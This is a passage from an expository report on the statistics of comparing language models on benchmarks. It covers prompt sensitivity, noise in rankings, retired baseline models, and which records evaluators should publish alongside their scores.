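Treating the 2,000 pairs of answers as 2,000 separate questions would wrongly shrink the standard error in this example to about 1.0 point. Miller found underestimates of a similar size in real data. The correct standard error was 1.9 times the naive one on a benchmark that asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, and three times the naive one on a reading test with many questions per passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites other recent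 work that found typical reported standard errors to be 40 to 60% too small.

The group can avoid this mistake by resampling whole questions. It draws 200 questions at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, keeps all 20 answers to each one, and recalculates the result. It repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *evalci* (2026) introduces a software library for paired comparisons of this kind.

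Resampling also gives an interval for the prompts' contribution. With data like these, the standard error would be about 2.6 points, so the 95% interval around the 4.5-point estimate would run from about −0.6 to 9.6. The group has good reason to distrust the reported 8.5-point gap, but 200 questions with one answer each aren't enough to show that the prompt caused half of it.

These intervals apply only to the ten prompts in the table. To make a claim about other prompts of the same kind, the group has to treat the prompts as a sample too. The ten gaps have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, which adds a standard error of 3.5/√10, or 1.1 points. Combining the two errors gives √(1.8² + 1.1²) ≈ 2.1 points and an interval from about −0.1 to 8.1. This interval is slightly too wide, because some of the same noise enters both errors, but the data are now barely enough, if at all, to show that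 the new model is better.

### Which reversals could be noise

*Brittlebench*, first published in March 2026, measures how often a small change to the input alters the ranking of six open models, three Qwen3 and three Llama. The changes include typos, extra spaces, paraphrases and rows of quotation marks around the prompt. A single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

That figure counts any change of order, even two neighbours swapping places. Rank correlations measure how large the changes were, with 1 meaning that two orders are identical. With six models, one swap between neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.94, and one model moving two places lowers it to 0.83. Without worked examples, most of the prompt changes gave average correlations between 0.80 and 0.91, so the order typically changed little. Adding line breaks or quotation marks around the prompt changed the order more,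 with correlations of 0.63 and 0.67.

Many of the small changes in ranking could be noise. Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B, for example, averaged 66.4% and 64.7% on the unaltered multiple-choice benchmarks, and a lead that small could easily reverse on a benchmark with a few hundred questions. Each model answered each version of a question only once. Repeating the unaltered prompts with new seeds would have shown how often the ranking changes even with the same prompt.

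Other reversals are much too large to be due to chance. The table gives scores on GSM8K, which has about 1,300 test questions, so the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of roughly 2 points.

| GSM8K accuracy (%) | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 65.05 | 53.75 | 11.30 |
| Typos and other changes to words | 50.17 | 50.53 | −0.36 |
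| Padding around the prompt | 20.47 | 49.23 | −28.76 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 53.72 | 65.58 | −11.86 |

It is less certain what these reversals imply about reasoning. The paper attributes Qwen3's losses to unstable reasoning, but the model's original score was already suspiciously low. A much smaller and older Qwen model scored 88.6% on GSM8K in Pushkin and colleagues' tests. The harness may have failed to extract many of Qwen3's answers, and padding may have made these failures more common.

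*Brittlebench* also divides the variance in whether a model answers correctly into two parts. One comes from differences in question difficulty, and the other from the model getting the same question right under one version of the prompt and wrong under another. The second part is roughly half of the total for most of the open models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. *Brittlebench* calls this an upper bound on the prompt's effect because each version was run only once, so the second part also includes random variation between runs.

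A prompt can also account for half of the variance without accounting for half of the gap between models. When a model gets about as many questions newly right as newly wrong under a new prompt, as in Hua and colleagues' experiments, the changes add to the prompt's part of the variance but hardly move the score.

*Evaluation is All You Need* averages 64 runs for each setting, which makes the noise easier to estimate. Moving the instruction from after the question to before it changed the AIME 2024 scores of 20 models by between 0 and 3 points. A repeat of the original setup matched the first result to within 0.05 points for 18 of the 20 models, but independent repeats would normally differ by more. Single runs of the smallest distilled model have a standard deviation of about 6 points, so two averages of 64 runs should typically differ by about 0.8. The repeat probably reused the same random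 seeds. Moving the instruction changed the scores by 1.0 point on average, barely more than new seeds alone would, so these results are weak evidence that its position matters.

The GPQA-Diamond results in the same study are much stronger. Changing the order of the option labels changed scores by 5 to 16 points, and moving the correct answer out of first place changed them by 1 to 12. Two averages of 64 runs on this benchmark should differ by only about half a point by chance. Some open evaluation frameworks always put the correct answer first, so a baseline from one of them may be several points too high to compare with a score from a test that shuffles the options.

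Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, tested whether a model's best prompt stays the best when the sample of questions changes. They ran three small open models with 20 prompts each on random subsets of GSM8K and MMLU, using five subsets of each size. Even with 200 GSM8K questions per subset, no prompt came first on more than three of the five subsets. On MMLU subsets of that size, Mistral-7B did best with a different prompt each time.

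Du and colleagues describe the five subsets as random seeds, but the models always chose their most likely next token, so only the questions changed. Their result is mostly sampling error, because 200 questions are too few to separate prompts whose scores differ by a few points. Clearly bad prompts did stay near the bottom. The best prompt's score on a small test can therefore be roughly right even if that prompt won by luck, but the test gives little evidence about which prompt is best.

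One paper suggests choosing prompts by their average score minus a penalty for how much the score varies between subsets. In its tests on held-out subsets, this cautious method beat choosing by the average alone in 6 of 18 settings, lost in 4 and tied in 8, which is hardly evidence of an improvement.

Selection is also a problem for one of Mizrahi and colleagues' results. They compared the original prompts with the best paraphrases for four OpenAI models, and the difference was significant by McNemar's test in 26 of 40 cases. But they chose each best paraphrase from a shortlist of ten using the same questions on which they reported results, which makes some of these differences look larger and more certain than they are.

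### Estimating the average with fewer runs

In January 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues called for multi-prompt evaluation on the basis of 6.5 million model answers. A typical task had more than 175 paraphrased instructions. Few teams can collect that many answers for a baseline. For the OpenAI models, the researchers estimated the average from fewer answers by drawing a random paraphrase for each question, scoring the whole set, and repeating this 20 times. A single pass needs no more answers than an ordinary run and gives an unbiased, though noisier, estimate of A(m). When comparing two models this way, it makes sense to give both the same randomly drawn prompt on each question so that their answers can be paired.

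This method can't show how scores differ from prompt to prompt. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval for that purpose. It tests each prompt on a small share of the questions and each question with a small share of the prompts, keeping both shares as even as possible. It then fits a model from educational testing, in which the chance of a right answer depends on how good the prompt is (θ) and how hard the question is (β):

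P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

The fitted model estimates results for the combinations of prompt and question that weren't tested. Testing 100 prompts on all of MMLU would take about 1.4 million answers per model. PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution of scores with about 28,000, as many as two ordinary runs produce. It needs more data to estimate scores for the best and worst prompts than for the middle of the distribution. In its simplest form, it also assumes that a better prompt raises the chance of a correct answer on every question, which doesn't fit Hua and colleagues' results.

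When Maia Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models with 100 prompts each, scores on a single MMLU subject typically varied by about 10 points between the best and worst prompt. For all 57 subjects combined, the spread was fairly small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under every prompt. Part of the 10 points is probably chance, because a subject has only about 250 questions on average. If each prompt changed a random 10% of the answers, the best and worst of 100 prompts would be about 10 points apart on a subject of that size. Over the full benchmark's 14,000 questions, such changes would nearly cancel out. A large benchmark therefore gives some protection against small format changes, but not against a prompt that stops a model from reasoning.

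Mixed models are a more general tool. They estimate some effects, such as each language model's ability, as fixed quantities and treat others, such as each question's difficulty, as random draws from a larger population. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues applied them to 22 language models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, 2026).

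The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's expected score on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, its expected score on all questions of that kind. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider in NIST's announcement, *New Report*, because they account for uncertainty from which questions were chosen for the test. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the GPQA-Diamond questions but not on all questions of that kind. For generalized accuracy, the mixed model gave narrower intervals than simpler methods but required more assumptions about the data.

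NIST's analysis separates variation between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. An evaluator who is comparing prompts can add two more terms:

log-odds of a right answer = model + question + prompt + (model × prompt)

The last term is the interaction. Treating the prompts as random draws gives an interval that applies to prompts in general, like the wider interval in the invented example. A mixed model can also handle missing combinations, such as a prompt that was too expensive to run on every question. With only two or three prompts, though, its estimate of how much prompts vary is little better than a guess, and the ordinary paired comparison for each prompt is easier to check.

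### Which prompts to average over

The average gap between two models can depend on the mix of prompts in the set. In the invented example, the new model leads by 6.6 points on the five prompts without worked examples and by 1.4 points on the five with them. The difference of 5.2 points has a standard error of about 1.7, so it is probably real. The even split gives an average gap of 4.0 points. With eight prompts without worked examples and two with them, the average gap would be about 5.6 points. Adding hundreds more prompts in either proportion would narrow the interval around the average, but it would not show which proportion is right.

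Existing studies choose their prompt sets in very different ways. Mizrahi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions, Maia Polo and colleagues varied separators and other formatting on MMLU, and *Brittlebench* adds typos and stray characters. An average over inputs with typos is useful to someone whose customers type carelessly, but it has little bearing on a gap between two papers whose prompts contain no such errors. Maia Polo and colleagues list how to choose the prompts as a question their method leaves open.

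For a comparison with a published baseline, a sensible set of prompts would include those that earlier papers and the main evaluation libraries have used on the same benchmark, along with the two used to measure the published gap. Choosing the set still takes judgment, because few-shot prompts were standard for older models and would dominate a list drawn from older papers. Researchers should at least fix the list before they run either model, because anyone who has seen the ten gaps in the table could defend an average of 1.4, 4.0 or 6.6 points by choosing which prompts to call typical.

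## Comparing with a baseline that cannot be rerun

A crossed design needs new answers from the old model, which researchers sometimes can't get. The developer may have retired the model or changed it without renaming it. It may also never have released the model, which is why Microsoft couldn't try its own prompt on Gemini Ultra and why critics couldn't rerun several models trained by reinforcement learning. Sometimes the model is available but the prompts or questions aren't, or a rerun costs too much. Researchers then need a substitute for the missing score, S(old, p_new), and every substitute supports a narrower claim than a rerun would.

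### How baselines disappear

OpenAI shut down text-davinci-002, the GPT-3 model used in the 2022 chain-of-thought experiments, on January 4, 2024, according to *PSA* (2023), a notice on its developer forum. Researchers can no longer rerun it to find out why two papers got different GSM8K scores from it with the same eight examples.

*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) counted 8,931 uses of the 50 most common models in biomedical papers. In 42% of those uses, the developer had already retired the model or was due to retire it within two years of publication. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) ranked eight models on a hosting service, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. These were open models, so other people may still be able to download them, but not with the host's settings.

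A change to a model is harder to notice when its name stays the same. During the translation study in *When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard* (2026), a hosted Gemma model began to reason at length before answering. With the same code and prompts, its average output fell from 244 characters to 34, and 185 of 300 outputs were empty because the reasoning had used up the token limit. Anyone who reran it as a baseline after the change would have badly underrated it.

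Two names can also lead to the same model. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), requests for deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner both reached deepseek-v4-flash. In *The Quine Test* (2026), a model name without a version number led to an older Mistral model, which the researchers discovered only by comparing its answers with those of a copy hosted elsewhere.

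### A replication blocked by a retired model

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, tried to repeat 18 software-engineering studies that used OpenAI models. Retired models hindered the replication of at least four. One of these, by Ahmed and colleagues, tested whether adding automatically extracted facts about a program to the prompt helps a model summarize code. Most of its experiments used code-davinci-002, which OpenAI had since withdrawn, so Angermeir and colleagues couldn't repeat the tests of how much each kind of fact contributed.

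They could repeat a smaller part on gpt-3.5-turbo. Ahmed and colleagues hadn't recorded which version they used, so Angermeir and colleagues chose a version that was still available and ran it 30 times. The added facts still raised scores slightly for Java but now lowered them for Python and PHP. Angermeir and colleagues suspect that the newer version needs different prompting. Their result is a reason not to use the method on that version, but it can't show whether the original finding was right for the original model.

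### Running the new model with the old prompt

If the old prompt is still available, researchers can run the new model with it and subtract the old model's published score, which gives S(new, p_old) − S(old, p_old). This holds the prompt fixed without rerunning the old model. The new run also has to use the old extraction rule, and the published score has to come from the prompt that the paper describes.

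The old prompt may handicap the new model, though. *Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction* (2023) compares two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo at writing tests that reproduce reported software bugs. With the same prompt, the March 2023 version reproduced 164 bugs and the June version only 72. The June version had started to write whole test files instead of single tests, and the program that processed the output couldn't handle them. After the researchers moved the examples into the system message and stressed the required format, the June version did about as well as the March version.

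A win for the new model under the old prompt is therefore more informative than a loss, especially if the earlier team had tuned that prompt for its own model, because a loss may only mean that the new model answers in a different form. But a win means little if the prompt also lowered the old model's score, as Qwen's own chat template did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### Using a related model's prompt effect

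Another option is to run a related model that is still available under both prompts and assume that the old model's score would have changed by the same number of points. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, provide data for checking this assumption. They ran eight open models on 5,000 grade-school word problems with the usual eight worked examples, then rewrote the solutions in those examples under headings for the given facts, the quantity to find and the calculation.

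| Accuracy (%) | Usual examples | Structured examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 12.0 | 14.5 | 2.5 |
| Gemma-7B-it | 22.8 | 28.3 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.1 | 71.2 | 10.1 |
| Phi-2 | 39.7 | 46.0 | 6.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 79.4 | 76.2 | −3.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 27.5 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Mathstral-7B | 75.1 | 77.7 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.4 | 13.2 | −34.2 |

The two Mistral models changed by nearly the same amount, so either would have been a good stand-in for the other. The three Gemma models all improved, but by 2.5 to 10.1 points. If Phi-2 had been retired, Phi-3.5-mini would have given an estimate with the wrong sign, 9.5 points too low. Running only one related model wouldn't reveal this problem. Running two or three at least shows whether their scores change by similar amounts, and if they don't, their average change isn't a trustworthy estimate for the missing model.

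### When a bound is enough

A claim that the new model is better doesn't always need an exact prompt effect. If published results suggest that the change of prompt would have moved the old model's score by between L and U points, the model effect lies between

reported gap − U and reported gap − L

Suppose a retired model scored 70% on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions with the usual examples, and three new models answered the same questions with structured examples. The changes in the table above, excluding Llama-3-8B, range from about −3 to 10 points. The old model's answers to individual questions are lost, so the scores can't be paired question by question, and sampling error adds about 3 points in each direction.

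| New model's score (%) | Reported gap | Gap after allowing for the prompt | Gap after also allowing for sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 | 16 | 6 to 19 | 3 to 22 |
| 82 | 12 | 2 to 15 | −1 to 18 |
| 76 | 6 | −4 to 9 | −7 to 12 |

If the assumed range is right, the first model is better than the retired one by 3 to 22 points. The second seems to be ahead, but its lead is no longer clear once sampling error is included. The third could be better or worse than the retired model even before sampling error is included.

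Leaving out Llama-3-8B does not change the first model's minimum lead, because if the structured examples would have lowered the retired model's score by 34 points, the new model's true lead would only be larger. The risk is that the retired model would have gained more than 10 points. Llama-3.1-8B gained 14 points on GSM8K from "Let's think step by step", and a gain that large would make the 16-point gap inconclusive. The range should therefore come from the same kind of prompt change on similar models, though it is still an informed guess about the retired model.

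### Saved outputs and unranked scores

If the earlier team saved the old model's outputs, other researchers can apply a new extraction rule to them, pair the answers with the new model's and recalculate the uncertainty. They still can't learn how the old model would have responded to another prompt.

Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, so could keep analysing them after the host withdrew half the models. Some models had answered the same prompts in several rounds of testing, and changing the rule for combining those rounds altered the results of four of the eight models, which a summary table alone would not have shown.

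Readers can recalculate the main result of *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), a 40.7-point gap, from 4,799 stored judgments in its replication files. According to the documentation, this checks the recorded numbers and is not a new measurement. The public test materials also differ from the original input, so anyone who runs a model on them has to report the result separately from the 40.7-point gap.

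When no substitute for an old benchmark score is available, a paper can list the score with its date, model version and known prompt details, but leave it out of the ranking and make no claim about which model is better.

### Apple's GSM-Symbolic

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. It tested 25 models with the usual eight worked examples, and most scored lower on the new versions than on the originals.

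In a second test, GSM-NoOp, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that shouldn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44, 58 and 88 kiwis, and five of them are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from about 95% to 63% on questions like this. Worked examples that also contained irrelevant clauses didn't help the two models whose results they describe. They concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and don't reason logically.

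The models are now outdated, but people still cite the conclusion. It is hard to check because Apple didn't record the exact model versions and never released the NoOp questions.

### Retests of the new names and numbers

ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* describes a reanalysis that used only Apple's published scores. For 21 of the 25 models, the difference in scores between the original questions and the new versions was not statistically significant. Three models did significantly worse on the new versions and one did better. The NoOp losses were significant for every model. The reanalysis could not pair each original question with its new versions because it lacked the models' answers to individual questions, so it may have missed some real drops.

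Two of the four significant differences probably come from a misprint. In Długosz and colleagues' copy of Apple's table, Gemma-7B and its instruction-tuned version have exactly the same average and spread on the new questions, and so do the two versions of Llama-3-8B. When they ran the base models themselves, Gemma-7B's drop shrank from 24.4 points to 0.3, and Llama-3-8B's 13.6-point gain became a 7.6-point drop. Reanalyzing published scores can't correct this kind of error.

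Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the open models with the original prompt and used a mixed model that accounted for the difficulty of each question. Eight models showed a significant drop when tested individually, but only Phi-2's drop remained significant after a correction for testing 20 models. This weakens Apple's claim about individual models more than its claim about the general trend. Nineteen of the 20 models still scored lower on the new versions, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. With only 100 original questions, a drop of that size can't be confirmed for a single model.

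The cause of the drop is less certain. The new versions contain larger numbers than the originals, and after allowing for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Switching to the structured examples also shrank the drop, from 7.9 points to 0.8 for Gemma-2-9B and from 6.9 to 0.3 for Mathstral. Some shrinkage was likely anyway, because Długosz and colleagues tried the other prompts only on models that had shown a significant drop with the first one. Still, the size of the drop clearly depends on the worked examples as well as the model.

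For their retest, Długosz and colleagues downloaded the latest version of each model, which may not be the one Apple used. They may also have missed small details of Apple's prompt, such as trailing spaces. They think these differences could explain why their scores differ from Apple's by up to 27 points. However, the largest mismatches all involve base models whose published scores repeat those of the instruction-tuned versions. Without these models, no mismatch exceeds 11 points. The retest also left out GPT-4o and OpenAI's three other closed models, so it doesn't test Apple's results for the strongest models in its study.

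### The retest with new distractors

In March 2026, other researchers repeated the NoOp test on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They kept the eight worked examples and the rule of taking the last number in the output as the answer, and they used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Because Apple's questions were unavailable, they had Claude Opus 4.6 add a distracting clause to each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, and 945 of the resulting questions were usable.

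On these questions, accuracy fell about as much as in Apple's study. But many of the clauses could reasonably change the answer, such as one saying that reviewers later counted three of a player's baskets as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the 945 clauses as truly irrelevant. On those 117 questions, the models' accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss.

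With 117 questions and accuracy near 95%, each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the result rules out a 32-point loss on the filtered questions but not a loss of a few points. The filter is also uncertain. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the questions, while a second model, Claude Opus, kept 36%, and the two often disagreed about individual clauses. The losses were insignificant with either filter. Some of the newer models also had to run at a temperature of 1, while Apple had always taken the most likely next token.

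The questions are the largest uncontrolled difference. The retest shows that ambiguous clauses can cause a loss as large as the one Apple reported, but it doesn't show that they caused the loss in Apple's test. The small kiwis in Apple's own example still count as kiwis, although a reader might wonder why the question mentions them. Someone would have to check the original questions to find out how many of Apple's clauses were ambiguous.

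## What to publish with the result

Later researchers could only partly check Apple's GSM-Symbolic results because Apple had left out the exact model versions and the NoOp questions. A team with a new result can avoid this problem by publishing such records with it. The team usually has them at that point, but may be unable to recreate them once a host retires the model.

### What each record makes possible

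The inventory of prompt parts that readers now reconstruct from papers and code would mostly be unnecessary if teams published the following.

| Record | What other researchers can do with it |
|---|---|
| The exact prompt as sent, after templating | Run another model on the same text, and spot a missing marker or a template applied twice |
| Harness name, version and run command | Rebuild the remaining prompts, and check whether later code changes affect the comparison |
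| Sampling settings, output limit and number of answers | Repeat the run, and see whether one model had more attempts or more room to reason |
| Extraction code | Score a new model's answers by the same rule |
| The output for every question | Rescore the old model without running it, and pair its answers with a new model's |
| Number of prompts tried and how the team chose one | Estimate how much luck in the choice may have raised the score |
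| A mark on each score showing whether it was copied or rerun | See which gaps come from models tested under the same setup |

A paper that prints only its instruction leaves out the system message, markers and separators, any of which can change a score. One complete prompt shows the layout, but if the harness draws worked examples at random, every question has a different prompt, and readers need either all the prompts or the seed and the pool of examples. On a multi-step task, the log should include what the model received at each turn.

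Evaluators can't always get the final text a model receives, because a company that serves a model through an API usually applies the chat template on its own servers. The closest substitute is to publish the raw request, the model version and the date of the run.

Saved outputs can also expose faults in the benchmark itself. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes grading errors in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test. If the answer key was wrong, an agent that was confident in its correct solution looked overconfident. When the researchers kept only tasks with verified answers, almost every agent's measured ability to predict its own success improved.

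The number of prompts a team tried matters most when it chose among them using the test questions. For a model that scores about 80% on GPQA-Diamond with any prompt, keeping the best of 16 prompts inflates the score by up to about 5 points on average, and keeping the best of three by up to about 2.4. Readers who know the number of prompts can therefore estimate roughly how large the inflation could be. A team that chose its prompt on separate questions should say which ones, since its test score is then not inflated in this way.

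### A results table before and after marking

The numbers in this example are invented. A team tests its new model on a 500-question benchmark and publishes the usual kind of table.

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| New model | 84.0 |
| Model A | 80.0 |
| Model B | 78.5 |

The team then reruns Model A and marks where each score came from.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Source of the score | Worked examples | Answers per question | Prompts tried |
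|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 84.0 | Own run | None | 4, averaged | 6 |
| Model A | 82.5 | Rerun in the same harness | None | 4, averaged | 6 |
| Model A | 80.0 | Copied from its developer | 5 | 1 | Not stated |
| Model B | 78.5 | Copied from its developer | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The lead over Model A falls from 4.0 points to 1.5, which could easily be due to chance on 500 questions. The lead over Model B is still 5.5 points, but readers can now see that the two models may have had very different prompts.

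In a table with many benchmarks, a letter after each score can replace the extra columns, with "c" for copied, "r" for rerun and the details in a note. Each score has to have its own letter. Google's main table for Gemini Ultra, for example, combined copied and rerun scores for GPT-4, so a single label for GPT-4 would have been wrong for some benchmarks.

The benchmark's name can be ambiguous too. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5 scoring 0.994 on "MATH". The score, from Artificial Analysis, is for MATH-500, a 500-question set. Someone who copied it under the shorter name could easily end up comparing results on different questions.

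### How much evaluators disclose

Reuel and colleagues built a database of published scores and used it in June 2026 to audit how well people document them. It covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, taken from evaluation libraries, leaderboards and contributors. They grouped these into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% of the combinations lacked a record of at least one setting needed for a rerun. The output limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%.

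For ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks, the audit required only the temperature and the output limit, so a record with both settings and no prompt counted as complete. The 96.5% therefore doesn't measure how often prompts are missing. Requiring the prompt as well could only have left the figure the same or raised it.

However, a developer may have published a setting that is blank in the database. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the database had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator. The outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of the required settings on average, and the developers' contained none. But DeepSeek, for example, published both settings for R1's GPQA-Diamond score in an appendix, which a database that collects scores from leaderboards or launch tables could easily miss. The database therefore probably understates how much developers disclose.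 Still, the lack of settings in the developers' records suggests that people rarely copy the settings along with a score, and published baselines are usually copied.

The audit's figure for benchmark documentation should be read with similar caution. The median benchmark had about three of the 28 fields the researchers looked for (10.7%). Many of the 28 fields come from separate benchmark cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card.

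Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from more than one party, so readers who doubt a copied score usually have no second score to compare it with. The researchers could compare scores from different organizations on the same metric in 181 cases, and in 94 of these (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5%. Some of these differences are probably noise, because the 5% threshold ignores sampling error. Two single runs of one model on GPQA-Diamond with the same setup have differed by almost 14 points. With so many settings missing, nobody can tell how many of the 94 differences come from prompts.

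An evaluator can also document its tests well and then lose the details in a summary, as ARC Prize did with its harness labels.

### What the guidance recommends

NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft of NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary guidance for developers, companies that deploy models and outside evaluators. NIST invited comments until March 31 and appears not to have issued a final version by early December.

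NIST's draft, as quoted in Princeton University's comment, warns that a statistical analysis may not account for prompt format, and that "variations in these factors may introduce random or systematic variations". Systematic variation is the problem with baselines copied from other papers, because a confidence interval calculated from one prompt doesn't include it. The draft also recommends that evaluators "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", and describes the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want NIST to make transcripts a prerequisite for evaluating the safety of AI agents.

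More detailed advice on choosing prompts came in July 2026 from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* separates scoring from prompting. Scoring "should always be comparable", with the same criteria and graders for every model. Prompts and settings should stay constant when the evaluator wants to know how models handle a specific prompt. When the aim is to find out what a model can do, the evaluator may need to adapt the prompt, because one that suits a model badly "tells you little about what that model could do". Under this guidance, the choice between a shared prompt and the best prompt for each model depends on the evaluator's purpose.

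Evaluators who adapt the prompt should record "what was changed, why it was changed, and how the change affected results". They should also keep full logs with the prompt templates, scoring settings, model version, hosting company and commit hash, and label each log as a debugging, development or final run. These labels would let an outsider count the prompts the team tried before the final one.

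As a starting point, the Network suggests using 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score, but this split works badly for comparisons with published baselines. On GPQA-Diamond, it would leave 40 to 59 questions for the final score. For a score near 80%, the standard error would be roughly 5.2 to 6.3 points, about twice that of the full test. The baseline, measured on all 198 questions, would also cover questions that the new result doesn't. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of tuning questions matters more. A team that wants to compare its model with a published score can tune on similar questions from elsewhere and keep the whole benchmark for the test. If it can't, and the baseline's results for every question are public, it can at least recalculate the baseline's score on the questions it held out for the final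 score.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much shorter disclosure, a one-page card that developers would display wherever people can download or use a model. For each benchmark, the card lists the ability it tests, the metric, a zero-shot score and any score from another kind of prompting. The aim is for every model to have results under "at least one comparable prompting strategy".

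The sample card for OLMo 2 7B Instruct, an open model, suggests how much developers would have to change. Three of its nine capability benchmarks have only a zero-shot score and the other six have only a few-shot score, so readers can't tell from the card how much the prompt affects any of the results. For GSM8K, the card lists 85.1% with eight worked examples and reasoning, but the zero-shot column is empty.

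Short labels can also be misleading. "8-shot CoT" doesn't identify the eight examples, and in the 2022 coin-flip experiment, accuracy depended heavily on who had written them. A footnote on the sample card describes the prompt for IFEval, the instruction-following test, as "Loose", a word that in IFEval normally refers to a more lenient way of scoring replies, not to the prompt. A card is therefore useful for finding the full records but shouldn't replace them.

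### Shared prompts and version numbers

Another approach is for everyone to use the same prompts. OLMES, a standard that the Allen Institute for AI introduced in 2024, specifies the layout, five hand-picked worked examples and the scoring rule for each of ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Small base models often fail to connect an answer with its letter, as the dispute over MMLU scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard showed. OLMES therefore tests each model twice, once with lettered options and once by comparing the probabilities of the answers' text, and keeps the higher score, in effect choosing the better of two prompts for each model. If two papers follow the standard, either can copy the other's scores with much less risk of a prompt confound.

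EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness is more flexible, so its name alone doesn't identify the prompt. But it gives each task a version number, prints that number beside the score and can save every prompt and output. Researchers who use it can publish most of the records listed above with little extra work.

Version numbers help only if they change when scores stop being comparable. The Network recommends a common software scheme in which the first number marks a significant redesign, the second an addition or adjustment, and the third a bug fix. A repair to the answer-extraction code might therefore change only the last number, even though it could move a score by tens of points. The rule in Inspect Evals is better for this purpose because it depends on whether scores stay comparable.

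### Correcting a confound after publication

Disclosure lets other people find a confound and sometimes correct it, but the published gap remains confounded until someone corrects it. Google's technical report let readers correct the comparison between Gemini Ultra and GPT-4, but the product page still showed the mismatched scores.

If both models' outputs are saved, anyone can correct a difference in answer extraction by applying the same rule to both sets. Correcting a difference in prompts requires a new run, and a complete archive makes that run easier to set up if the old model is still available.

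Even a full record can leave the cause of a gap unclear. If two well-documented runs differ in their worked examples, temperature and output limit, readers can't tell how much each difference contributed. Reuel and colleagues' database has the same limitation. It flags when two scores for a model diverge and lists the settings that differ, such as the temperature or the number of worked examples, but somebody still has to test whether those settings caused the gap.

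### Reasons to withhold some records

Publishing every prompt also publishes the test questions. Developers may then train on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores will reflect memory as well as ability. Hiding the questions but releasing the outputs offers little protection, because models often restate a problem while solving it. Some benchmark creators add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find and remove the test from their training data, but this works only if developers look for the string.

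*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends disclosing the model's settings and its system and user prompts but withholding part of the test set. The withheld part may need to be large, because a developer can use the released questions to generate similar ones for training. Evaluators can share more with governments or other trusted parties than with the public.

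For a private test, a team can publish the prompt with a blank for the question, the answer-extraction code, and a list of question numbers with each model's mark. Another evaluator with access to the test can then repeat the run, and anyone can compare the models' results question by question. Outsiders still can't check whether the questions are sound, which is the problem with Apple's NoOp test.

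Companies may keep system prompts secret because they contain product rules or months of work that competitors would like to copy. But a score obtained with a secret prompt is a poor baseline because nobody else can give that prompt to another model. Ghosh (2026) makes the broader point in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that evaluations are harder to scrutinize or build on when their methods, code and data stay private. A company can keep its prompt secret and still give other researchers a useful baseline by also testing the model with a simple public prompt and reporting both scores. If it publishes only the score from the secret prompt, the table should list the prompt as undisclosed so that readers don't assume it was standard.

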